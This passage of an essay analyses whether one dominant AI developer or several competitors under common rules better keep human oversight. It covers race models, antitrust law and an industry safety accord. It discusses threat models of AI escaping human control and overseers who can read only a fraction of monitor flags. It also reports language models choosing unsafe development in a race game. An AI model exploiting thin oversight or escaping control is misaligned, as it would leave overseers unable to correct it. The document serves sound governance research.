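A single project's monopoly power could be limited. Forethought suggests letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, which would restore some of the access that a merger removes. The law could limit the project's profits, lobbying and media investments, and require it to disclose what its systems can do. In the most restricted version, the project would do only the initial training and safety testing, and private companies would do the rest with models almost as good as its best.

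Hadshar and Davidson think these checks would be easier to reverse than competition because they would be policies rather than conditions of survival. If a developer with rivals stops selling its best model, its customers can go elsewhere, and it loses money without anyone deciding to punish it. If a single project does the same, an official has to notice, object and win the argument against an organisation that may by then be the most powerful in the country. Hadshar and Davidson had seen no plan that would clearly stop such a project from ignoring its checks.

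This is a good argument, though it makes competition sound more permanent than it is. Rivals can merge or fall behind, and the antitrust law that keeps them apart is also a policy. Constitutions and independent courts are policies too, and some have lasted for centuries. They last partly because governments need the cooperation of people who would object to abolishing them, and AI may weaken that kind of dependence.

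Checks might last longer if they give outsiders something the project can't take back. To limit any leading developer, Forethought proposes requiring it to sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of the computing power used for its best model. (Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run a copy.) A later government could cancel the rule, but it couldn't easily recall the copies already sold. Those copies would go out of date, so the protection would last longest if progress were slow.

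### When the controller prefers AI

The dominant actor may not want to keep its own people in charge. Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons, apart from international competition, for a state to replace its officials with AI. AI administrators could work continuously, apply rules more consistently and eventually cost less. They also offer more control, because AI systems that stay under control, unlike human officials, don't build independent power bases, take bribes or refuse orders they think are wrong.

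The desire for control is a particularly strong motive for a ruler who has escaped external oversight. An officer who can stop the AI police system might one day use that power against the ruler, so giving that power to very few people would be safer for the ruler.

Those few people would have far too much to supervise. Even at Anthropic, which has thousands of staff, people read only a tiny fraction of the records that monitors flag. A few dozen loyal officers overseeing the administration of a whole country could hardly do better. They would have to rely on AI systems to tell them what other AI systems were doing, and might remain in charge in name only. So losing external oversight could lead to losing internal oversight as well, even without pressure from a rival.

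Drago and Laine describe something similar in companies. After AI has replaced everyone below the top managers, a board may decide that AI makes better strategic decisions than those managers and replace them too. Drago and Laine call this the most speculative part of their account and expect it at only a small number of firms. People who have worked hard to gain power also tend to want to keep it, so a ruler or founder might happily hand over routine decisions but refuse to give up the final say.

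### Rule by a few or by nobody

Even so, rule by a few people may be a smaller loss than rule by AI that no person can correct. The few would still need food, clean air and a habitable planet. Some might care about everyone else, and they could change their minds. Kulveit and colleagues think that the complete loss of human influence could end in human extinction, since an economy that no longer served people might stop producing what they need to live.

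For most people, though, the immediate loss of influence would be much the same. If 500 people control a country of 50 million, 99.999% of the population has no say. Past dictatorships have ended when rulers died or their armies deserted them. Automated security forces don't desert, and a ruler could order them to protect a chosen successor, so this kind of rule might last much longer.

Whether concentration is worth the risk depends partly on how these two outcomes compare. Suppose it lowers the probability that AI escapes all human control by *a*, and raises the probability of lasting rule by a few people by *b*. Let *r* be how bad rule by a few is, as a fraction of how bad it would be to lose control to AI. Leaving everything else aside, concentration is worthwhile only if

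*a* > *r* × *b*

If concentration lowers the probability of losing control to AI from 10% to 8% and raises the probability of rule by a few from 5% to 10%, then *a* is 0.02 and *b* is 0.05. Concentration is then worthwhile only if rule by a few is less than 40% as bad as losing control to AI. If concentration instead lowers the first probability from 40% to 30%, it is worthwhile even for someone who thinks the two outcomes are equally bad. These numbers are invented, but they show why people who are more worried about losing control of AI may be more willing to accept a monopoly.

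Hadshar and Davidson did not model this trade-off, but they put the probability of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%. They think it is very unclear whether a single Western project would be good or bad, but their best guess is that it would probably be harmful on balance because it would concentrate power. They doubt that it would make AI much safer, since they think regulation could restrain competing Western developers and merging them might provoke China to speed up.

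They list several ways they could be wrong. Regulation might fail to slow the race among Western companies. A single project might be the only kind that can protect its models from theft, or someone might design such a project with checks strong enough to last.

Forethought is more confident that how well either arrangement is carried out matters more than which one is chosen. A single project could be accountable or answer to almost nobody, and several competing projects could work under effective regulation or under rules that waste their time without preventing disasters.

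## The view that several competitors under common rules are safer than one

Hadshar and Davidson think regulation could restrain AI developers while they compete. People who share this view want to keep several companies in the market, so that customers and governments have alternatives, but stop any company from gaining an advantage by dropping human oversight. Competition itself may help prevent this, if careless companies lose more from their failures than they save.

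### How competition can reward oversight

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the company has tried to show that it can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially. He hopes to get AI companies to compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top".

This view depends on careless firms losing money when their products fail. Customers may leave after an accident, insurers may raise premiums, and courts may order the firm to pay compensation. Rivals have the expertise to find faults in each other's products, and they gain customers by publicising those faults.

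In the earlier example, a unit of output costs 60 to produce with human oversight and 50 without it. Suppose each unsupervised unit also causes an average of 20 in harm, which oversight would prevent. If careless firms pay for none of that harm, they drive the careful firm out as before. If they pay for three-quarters of it, their full cost rises to 65 per unit. A careless firm with one careful rival then earns 100 while the rival earns 225, and a careless firm with seven careful rivals has no reason to produce anything. Firms that keep oversight have the competitive advantage whenever careless firms pay for more than half of the harm they cause.

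A monopolist that bore three-quarters of the harm would also earn more with oversight (400) than without it (about 306). But if its managers misjudged the risk, there would be no careful competitor to take its customers.

There is some sign of a race to the top among AI developers. On the day Amodei published his essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). This is weak evidence about human oversight in general, because letting in a few evaluators is a much smaller burden on a company than making its AI agents wait for people.

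### When buyers can't tell and outsiders pay

Customers can reward oversight only if they know which firms have it. Suppose they would pay 15 extra for work done with oversight, and half of the firms provide it, but customers can't tell which ones. They will then pay every firm about 7.5 extra. Oversight costs a careful firm 10, so it loses about 2.5, while a careless firm keeps the full 7.5. As careful firms give up oversight, customers come to expect less of it and the extra payment shrinks. The economist George Akerlof described this process in 1970, using the example of used cars.

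AI developers publish long reports on the risks of their models, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Evaluators who work inside a company could help reveal what it leaves out, provided they can publish what they find.

Better information doesn't help if the harm falls on someone else. If a company's AI agent breaks into a stranger's computers, the company's customers may lose nothing and have no reason to leave. A court could make the company compensate the stranger, but only up to what the company owns. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the developer's expected loss is at most $100 million. It would save money by not spending $500 million a year on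 human oversight that removed the risk entirely.

Amodei no longer thinks a race to the top is enough. He writes that commercial incentives can also cause a race to the bottom, and that developers must now improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up.

### Tsoy's model of a provider and its clients

Tsoy studies how competition affects spending on safety when one company provides an AI model and several competing firms build their products on it. The firms could be travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers or it has to pay a fine. The provider doesn't bear these losses directly, but it can charge more for a safer model.

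The companies make their decisions in this order:

1. The provider chooses how much safety training to give the model.
2. It bargains with each client separately over the fee.
3. Each client chooses how much safety training to add for its own use.
4. The clients choose how much to produce, in Cournot competition.

At each step, everyone maximises profit while foreseeing the later steps. A client's cost per unit of output, before the provider's fee, is

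*c* = *a* + *b* / *N*^*β*

where *N* is the total amount of useful safety training, *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* is the extra cost of accidents when *N* = 1, and *β* determines how quickly accidents fall as training increases. If the client adds *k* units of training and the provider has supplied *n*, then

*N* = *k* + *n*^*ρ*

with *ρ* between 0 and 1, because the provider's general training is less useful to a travel agency than the agency's own data.

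A client adds training until the next unit would cost more than it saves. The total it wants is

*N*\* = (*βbA* / *λ*)^(1/(1+*β*))

where *λ* is the price of a unit of the client's training and *A* is the profit the client loses when its unit cost rises by 1. If the provider has already supplied this much, the client adds nothing. Otherwise it makes up the difference.

Competition makes the clients spend more on safety than would maximise the whole industry's profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking customers from other agencies. It counts those customers as a gain, but for the industry they are only a transfer. Tsoy's formulas imply that a client's own gain from lower costs exceeds the industry's gain by a factor of

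(2 + *γ*(*m* − 2)) / (2 − *γ*)

where *m* is the number of clients and *γ*, between 0 and 1, is how similar their products are. With five clients and *γ* = 0.5, the factor is about 2.3. If *β* = 1, each client wants the square root of that, or about 1.5 times as much safety training as would be best for the industry's profit.

This doesn't mean that adding competitors always increases safety. With the same values of *γ* and *β*, going from two clients to five reduces the training each one wants by about 17%. Each client sells less, so it gains less from lowering its cost per unit.

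The provider's training benefits every client, so with enough clients it may invest so much that they add no training of their own. But it has to bargain for its reward, and keeps only part of the gain it creates. Suppose clients pay by subscription, each bargain splits the gain equally, and *ρ* = 0.5. While the clients are still adding their own training, the provider supplies only about a quarter of the amount that would maximise the industry's profit, and the clients make up the shortfall at greater expense. If they rely entirely on the provider, the shortfall remains.

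The clients would together be willing to pay the provider for more safety training, but they don't because they bargain separately. A legal minimum can help. In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard for either the provider or the clients never reduces total safety training, although a very strict one may make the provider leave the market or the clients stop using AI. Tsoy assumes that regulators enforce these standards perfectly.

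The model covers minor errors and safety training but leaves out catastrophes and human reviewers. It also assumes that clients pay for their accidents, which isn't true when the harm falls on outsiders. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that a dominant AI provider would spend enough on safety just because it could afford to, since its profit from that spending depends on how much of the benefit it can charge for.

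### What a common rule changes

A common rule is a limit or standard that binds every competitor. It removes the advantage of dropping oversight without reducing the number of competitors. The table again uses the original example, in which careless firms pay for none of the harm they cause.

| Market | Price | Profit of each firm with oversight | Profit of each firm without it |
|---|---|---|---|
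| Five firms, no rule, no oversight | 58.3 | none | 69 |
| Five firms, all obeying the rule | 66.7 | 44 | none |
| Five firms, one breaking the rule | 65 | 25 | 225 |
| One firm, with oversight | 80 | 400 | none |

Five firms under the rule charge 66.7 for supervised work, while a careful monopolist charges 80. At the lower price, customers buy two-thirds more supervised work. This is a considerable advantage for people who want both human oversight and wide access to AI.

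The weakness of common rules is enforcement. A firm that secretly breaks the rule raises its profit from 44 to 225. If inspectors catch one violation in four, the fine has to exceed about 720 to make cheating less profitable than complying, which is more than three times the cheating firm's profit. Inspectors also have to find out whether reviewers are checking the AI's work or merely approving it.

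Common rules could also slow AI development considerably. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates that three developers would complete a dangerous final stretch in 18 months if they raced, and in 69 months if they were under a common rule or published every discovery immediately.

### The White House Accord

The leading American companies have agreed on a set of common standards, though not binding ones. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new official term for AI.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

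- The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, including any risk that they will help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons. It should also make sure that they don't break into computer systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
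- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards for AI safety. The accord raises the possibility of later laws but creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

None of the four layers specifies how much AI work people must review. A company could follow the accord while letting its agents act without human approval, provided it monitored them and reported to its board. The accord also sets no limit on speed, so Gan doesn't expect it to slow the race. The accord does provide for some external oversight, but Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's own firm sells AI assessments and might benefit from stricter requirements for auditors, but the question is fair because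 an auditor who depends on a company for future work has a reason to be lenient.

The signatories differ on how much they have achieved. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord a start and something the whole industry could agree to, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026). Amodei also called it only a start. But Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done, according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

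### Safety cooperation and antitrust law

Companies that want to go further face a legal problem. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors break it if they agree to raise prices, and they might also break it if they agree to improve their products more slowly.

In his September essay, Amodei asked the US government to mediate between developers or at least make their discussions possible. He thought the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption. The company's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then confirmed that it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind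 for several weeks.

On 18 September, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies agreed to slow AI development and that this would make their subscriptions less valuable. The subscribers want triple damages and a court order to stop the agreement. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, not leaked documents, and cites Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating.

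The subscribers accept that any company may slow down on its own and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption. They object to competitors replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint" (complaint, quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

It is hard to rely on companies to slow down individually, however, if those that do lose out to competitors. The complaint itself cites a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several AI developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The subscribers present the statement as an early sign of coordination, but the pressure it describes also explains why a developer might want its rivals to slow down at the same time.

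The fear of a cartel is still reasonable. Five firms under the common rule earn 44 each. They could use a meeting about safety to agree to cut their total output to the monopoly level, and present the cut as restraint. The price would then rise from 66.7 to 80, and each firm would earn 80. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". The Trump administration called it "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. That article describes companies seeking a broad exemption rather than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay.

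A slowdown could also protect the leading developer, which would stay ahead if all developers slowed down equally. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow.

American courts have been unsympathetic to the argument that competition is too dangerous. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe work. The Court thought that such arguments should be made to Congress.

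The best reply to the cartel objection is that companies can cooperate on safety without discussing prices, output or release dates. They can warn one another about a dangerous fault or agree on how to test for it. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves them more room for this than the dispute over a waiver suggests. Regulators could publish guidance on what companies may safely discuss, and courts could still punish any that used those discussions to fix prices. Constantin notes that the companies have nobody in Europe to ask for a waiver, so a US one might be of limited use abroad.

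This reply is less convincing for an agreement to slow down, because customers pay partly for the speed at which a company improves its products. Legislation would be a better basis for a slowdown, since the companies would be obeying a law instead of making a deal with one another. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for such a law. As listed in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, and giving evaluators the same access as employees. Two more would limit the speed of development, including by limiting how far AI systems may take over the work of improving AI.

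A law can still favour large companies. If complying with the common rule cost each firm in the example a fixed 50 on top of its reviewers, five firms earning 44 each before that cost could not all survive, but four earning 64 each could. So a rule meant to make several competitors safe can also reduce their number, unless the government keeps the fixed costs low or gives smaller firms lighter duties.

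## Whether fewer competitors make a race safer

A race model is a mathematical model in which competitors trade safety for speed because finishing first brings an advantage in winning a prize. Several economists and AI researchers have used such models to study whether a market with fewer AI developers would be safer. Most conclude that one developer is safer than two, but they disagree about whether going from five to two also helps.

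### Capability, safety and enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

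A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − *e* to each of the other teams, where *e* is their enmity towards the winner. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At *e* = 0 teams don't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by *ε*. The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

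*se* / *μ* = 1 / *n*, so *s* = *μ* / (*en*)

(If this comes to more than 1, the team chooses full safety.) With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams choose a safety of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the probability of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. A team's carelessness can cause a disaster only if that team wins, and each team is less likely to win when there are more of them. A team with no competitors would choose full safety.

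However, adding teams does not always raise the probability of disaster. The table gives this probability when *e* = 0.5, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas. A team can overtake a more capable rival by cutting safety when *μ* is low, but capability mostly decides the race when *μ* is high.

| What each team knows | *μ* = 1, two teams | *μ* = 1, five teams | *μ* = 4, two teams | *μ* = 4, five teams |
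|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 12% | 27% |

A race among five teams is slightly safer than a race between two when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which is less likely with five teams.

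The bottom row is probably closest to the situation of leading AI developers, because they can test one another's public models, although they may hide their best systems. In that row, the leader's safety is its lead over the second team divided by *e*. A leader that is far enough ahead can be completely safe, because the second team could not catch up even by cutting safety. The number of teams matters because it affects the size of the lead, which averages *μ*/(*n* + 1) and so halves when the number of teams rises from two to five.

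Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. They think splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations, and then only if the new teams somehow forgot what they knew about one another.

### Why two rivals might be the worst number

In that model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) instead assumes that any developer's AI can cause a catastrophe that harms all developers.

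The model is unusually relevant to human oversight because each developer chooses *x*, how much its AI may do independently. A higher *x* makes the AI more competitive, but at some unknown level of *x* the AI causes a catastrophe. The danger depends only on the highest *x*, so a developer that is more careful than its most reckless rival loses ground without making anyone safer. In equilibrium, all developers therefore choose the same *x*, and the one that most wants to win determines its level.

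Starting from that common level, a developer that raises its own *x* by 1% increases its chance of winning by

*α*(*N* − 1) / *N*²

percentage points, where *N* is the number of developers and *α* is how decisive a stronger AI is. With one developer, the fraction (*N* − 1)/*N*² is zero. It jumps to 0.25 with two, then falls to 0.22 with three and 0.16 with five. In a crowded field, a slightly stronger AI is less likely to decide who wins.

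Polborn concludes that a race is most dangerous with two rivals, at least if winning is worth little compared with avoiding the catastrophe. If that is right, letting five AI developers merge into two would increase the danger, and only a merger of the last two would reduce it. The number of developers matters less if a small advantage settles the contest. When *α*, which measures how decisive a small advantage is, is high enough, all developers remove every restriction, even if they value winning far less than avoiding the catastrophe.

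### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) later found that more competitors increase the danger. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety makes AGI less likely to be catastrophic but delays it.

The industry's total resources are fixed, so an extra firm brings no new chips or researchers. But it leads each firm to put a larger share of its resources into speed, to outpace the others, and a smaller share into safety. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

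The model also has a critical number of firms, below which a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI even after allowing for the risk. When there are more firms than that, each expects a loss but races anyway. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the authors' public policy school, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

Suppose ten equal firms are racing to build AGI, which has a 60% chance of being catastrophic. Every firm loses 100 in a catastrophe, and otherwise the winner gains 100. A firm loses 56 on average if it stays in the race, and 60 if it drops out and the danger stays the same.

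Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. If there are fewer firms than the critical number, it also makes a catastrophe less likely, because firms can then spend on safety as well as speed. Extra resources make a catastrophe more likely when there are more firms than that.

The case for dominance depends on the assumption that firms with resources to spare will put some of them into safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give a reason to expect this in a market with few firms, but not in a crowded one. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Limiting everyone's computing power could backfire in a market that is already concentrated.

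### When a lab accepts a month's delay

Gan models the last stage of the race, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of *N* AI labs decides what share of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them. If there is no catastrophe, each lab keeps a business worth *B*, and one lab also wins commercial leadership, a prize worth *Π*.

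Suppose a lab is deciding whether to arrive a month later. It has to weigh three things:

- **The danger it avoids.** Waiting gives the lab time to learn more about safety. If every lab waited a month, the industry's cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added together) would fall by *V*. One lab is responsible for only 1/*N* of the hazard, so waiting alone saves *V*/*N*.
- **Later income.** The lab discounts the future at a rate of *r* per month, so a month's delay costs it *r*.
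- **Lower odds of the prize.** A month's delay costs the lab *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N* of its expected value. Here *κ* is how strongly a head start affects who wins, and *π* = *Π*/(*Π* + *NB*) is the prize as a share of everything the labs could own. The factor *N* − 1 appears because a slower lab loses ground to every one of its rivals.

The lab accepts the delay only if the danger avoided is at least as large as the two costs:

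*V* / *N* ≥ *r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π* / *N*

Multiplying by *N* gives

*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

The right-hand side is the threshold that a month's delay has to meet. Its first part is *Nr* instead of *r* because the lab ignores how its caution benefits the other *N* − 1 labs. The second part comes from competition for the prize.

Gan sets *r* at 0.25% a month, *κ* at 0.075 and *Π* at three times *B*. A year's head start then multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. With three labs, *π* is 0.5 and the hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month.

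| Labs | Hurdle per month | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any number under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two, racing | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four, racing | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule in the table sets one research share for every lab, chosen to maximise their total value. If all the labs slow down together, none loses ground to the others, and the rule accounts for the danger to all of them. The condition is then *V* ≥ *r*.

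Gan derives the racing condition for two or more labs, but it can be extended to one. When *N* = 1, the contest term is zero and *Nr* equals *r*, so a lone lab faces the same hurdle as labs under a common rule. It would go just as slowly, with the same 6% risk. The size of the prize makes no difference, since the lab will win it whenever it arrives.

So in this model, a monopoly is no safer than a common rule that everyone obeys, but it has the advantage of needing no enforcement. Three labs under a common rule would each still gain by secretly speeding up, because a month's delay is worth far less than the 8.3% a competing lab would need to justify waiting.

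In Gan's model, adding a second lab raises the hurdle the most, from 0.25% to 5%. A third lab adds 3.3 percentage points and a fourth adds 2.3. Polborn's model also has its largest jump between one developer and two, but the models differ on what happens after that. On Gan's figures, merging four labs into two would still leave a 53% chance of catastrophe.

These figures assume that if all labs go at the same speed, the industry's total hazard doesn't depend on how many labs there are. Gan also tries a version in which each lab adds a fixed amount of hazard. The contest part of the hurdle is then highest with three labs, and each lab may slow down as more join. Total risk still rises in Gan's calculations as the number of labs goes from one to five, because more labs could cause the catastrophe.

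### Slowing down without a monopoly

A single careful lab reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If one of the three labs in Gan's model cuts its capability research to 0.06% of its computing power, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is about 27% of the improvement that a common rule would bring.

UChicago Harris reports a more hopeful result from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who find that if one company can convincingly commit to going more slowly, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals' response to a small slowdown depends on the prize. They slow down if *Π*/*B* is greater than *N*(*N* − 2), and speed up if it is smaller. With three labs the boundary is 3, which is the value Gan uses for *Π*/*B*, so rivals barely respond to a small change.

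Complete openness would end the race without reducing the number of labs. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, all of them would work from the same knowledge and none could get ahead, so speed would no longer help a lab win the prize. Each lab's research would also advance all of them equally, and Gan shows that the condition for accepting a delay then falls to *V* ≥ *r*.

This is an ideal case. A lab could keep some of its research private, or publish three months late and keep a three-month head start. Foreign rivals and criminals could also read the published findings.

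### Experiments with people and language models

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each person playing a company. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff.

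The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who was ahead won a prize of 100 but could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

The researchers found no difference in how safely people played when the maximum risk was 90% and when it was 60%, although they had predicted safer play at 90%. A separate test of people's willingness to gamble also did not predict how they played.

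They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. If a player was level with the opponent and had just played safely, the player's odds of choosing unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high when the opponent had just chosen it.

Being ahead also seemed to make people more careful. When both players had just played safely, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. That result is fragile, since it loses statistical significance if the analysis leaves out how people played in the first round. For players who had just chosen unsafe development against a safe opponent, the estimated odds of another unsafe choice rose slightly with a lead. So a lead may reassure people who were already careful but have little effect on those who got ahead by taking risks.

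Every race had two players, so the experiment can't show what happens when a rival disappears. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game, and then a version with three to five players. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. For GPT-5.4-nano the figures were 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's rate rose or fell steadily as competitors were added, and the larger games also had different payoffs and longer instructions.

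It is also unclear whether language models understand the game. When Pham and colleagues tested another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Telling models to play as a risk-seeking executive instead of a cautious one raised their unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. The wording of the instructions therefore mattered far more than the number of players, and the results are weak evidence of how competing companies would behave.

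### From speed to human oversight

Gan's hurdle can be applied to human oversight. Suppose a lab could have people approve every important step in its research, which would delay its arrival by a month and lower the hazard by 2%, measured in the same way as *V*. A lone lab would accept this because its hurdle is 0.25%, but a lab with even one rival would refuse because its hurdle is 5%. On these numbers, competition leads labs to reject a lot of worthwhile oversight that a lone lab would keep.

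However, Gan's model is about speed. It fixes each lab's safety research at 5% of its computing power, so it can't show whether competition makes labs spend less on safety. If labs in the model could choose, they would move all the computing power they use to serve customers into safety research, because the model leaves out the income from those customers, which real companies care about.

Gan tests what happens if every lab has to spend 25% on safety. The three labs then raise their capability research from 50% to 75%, and the probability of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 54%. Under a common rule on speed, the same safety spending would bring it down to 4%. A law that required more human oversight might fall short in the same way if it left companies free to speed up everything else.

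The inputs are also illustrative. The 75% risk comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose *κ* so that three labs would spend half their computing power on capability. Gan therefore assumes a fast race and works out how strong the competition must be to produce it. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to 4%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, no value of *κ* produces the assumed race. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%, although these don't assume development at full speed.

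Going slowly is also worthwhile only if the labs learn something about safety in the extra months. Otherwise it would just prolong the time they spend with dangerous systems, so a lone lab would not choose it and a common rule would not require it.

In Gan's model the catastrophe destroys the lab too. Even a lone lab has much less reason to prevent accidents that mainly hurt outsiders.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, work out when a monopolist would release an AI at the right time for society. The firm can release it now or test it first. Its timing is right only if

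(harm to others) / (harm the firm pays for) = (benefit to consumers) / (the firm's profit)

Suppose an accident would cost the firm 20 and everyone else 80, while a safe product would earn the firm 10 and benefit consumers by 20. The harm to others is then four times the firm's own loss, while the benefit to consumers is only twice the firm's own gain. Because the firm ignores a larger share of the harm than of the benefit, it is too willing to release the product early, and removing its rivals would not correct this.

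Competition can occasionally make firms more cautious. If two companies use very similar technology, each may wait for the other to release its product first and reveal whether it is safe. Choi and colleagues find that this happens when testing is relatively inaccurate. When testing is accurate, similar technology makes a race to release more likely, because there is a better chance that both products are safe and the first one will capture more of the market.

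### Whether the prize of dominance causes the race

A lone lab is safe in these models partly because it doesn't have to compete for the prize. But companies may be racing because they hope to become that lab. A government that promised to tolerate a monopoly at the end of the race would make winning more valuable, and so make the race more dangerous.

Gan finds that if speed had no effect on who won the prize, the three labs would spend 0.33% of their computing power on capability instead of 50%, and the probability of catastrophe would be 12% instead of 75%. This would close 91% of the gap between racing and a common rule. The contest for the prize has such a large effect partly because each lab also ignores the danger to the others. If the labs already took account of that danger, removing the contest would close only 39% of the original gap.

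Reducing the prize can lower the probability of catastrophe as much as removing a competitor. Going from three labs to two lowers that probability from 75% to 53%. With three labs, cutting the prize from 3*B* to *B* lowers it to 49%, and so does making speed half as important to who wins.

Timing also weakens the case for dominance. Gan counts the danger only until the labs reach the end of the period, so a lab that becomes dominant by winning the race gets its slack after the most dangerous part is over. A merger at the start would avoid this problem, and an early lead large enough to make the other labs give up might avoid it too. *Strategic preemption*, racing to keep a rival from winning, is hardest to stop when no lab has such a lead.

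*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the term "suicide region" for conditions in which firms invest and release AI as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by doing so. These conditions arise when the winner gets a substantial prize and later firms get little. Sharing the prize weakens the incentive to be first, and making firms liable for harm raises the cost of releasing an unsafe system.

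Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, study one way to share it. Developers agree in advance that whoever wins will give a fraction *τ* of its extremely large profits to good causes. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, this multiplies the enmity between them by

(1 − *τ*) / (1 − *τd*)

where *d* is how bad the developers consider such a donation, on a scale from 0 (as good as winning) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). Suppose there are two developers with *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, and each knows the other's capability. The probability of disaster is 67%. If they pledge half the profits and *d* is 0.2, their enmity falls to 0.56 and the probability of disaster to 45%.

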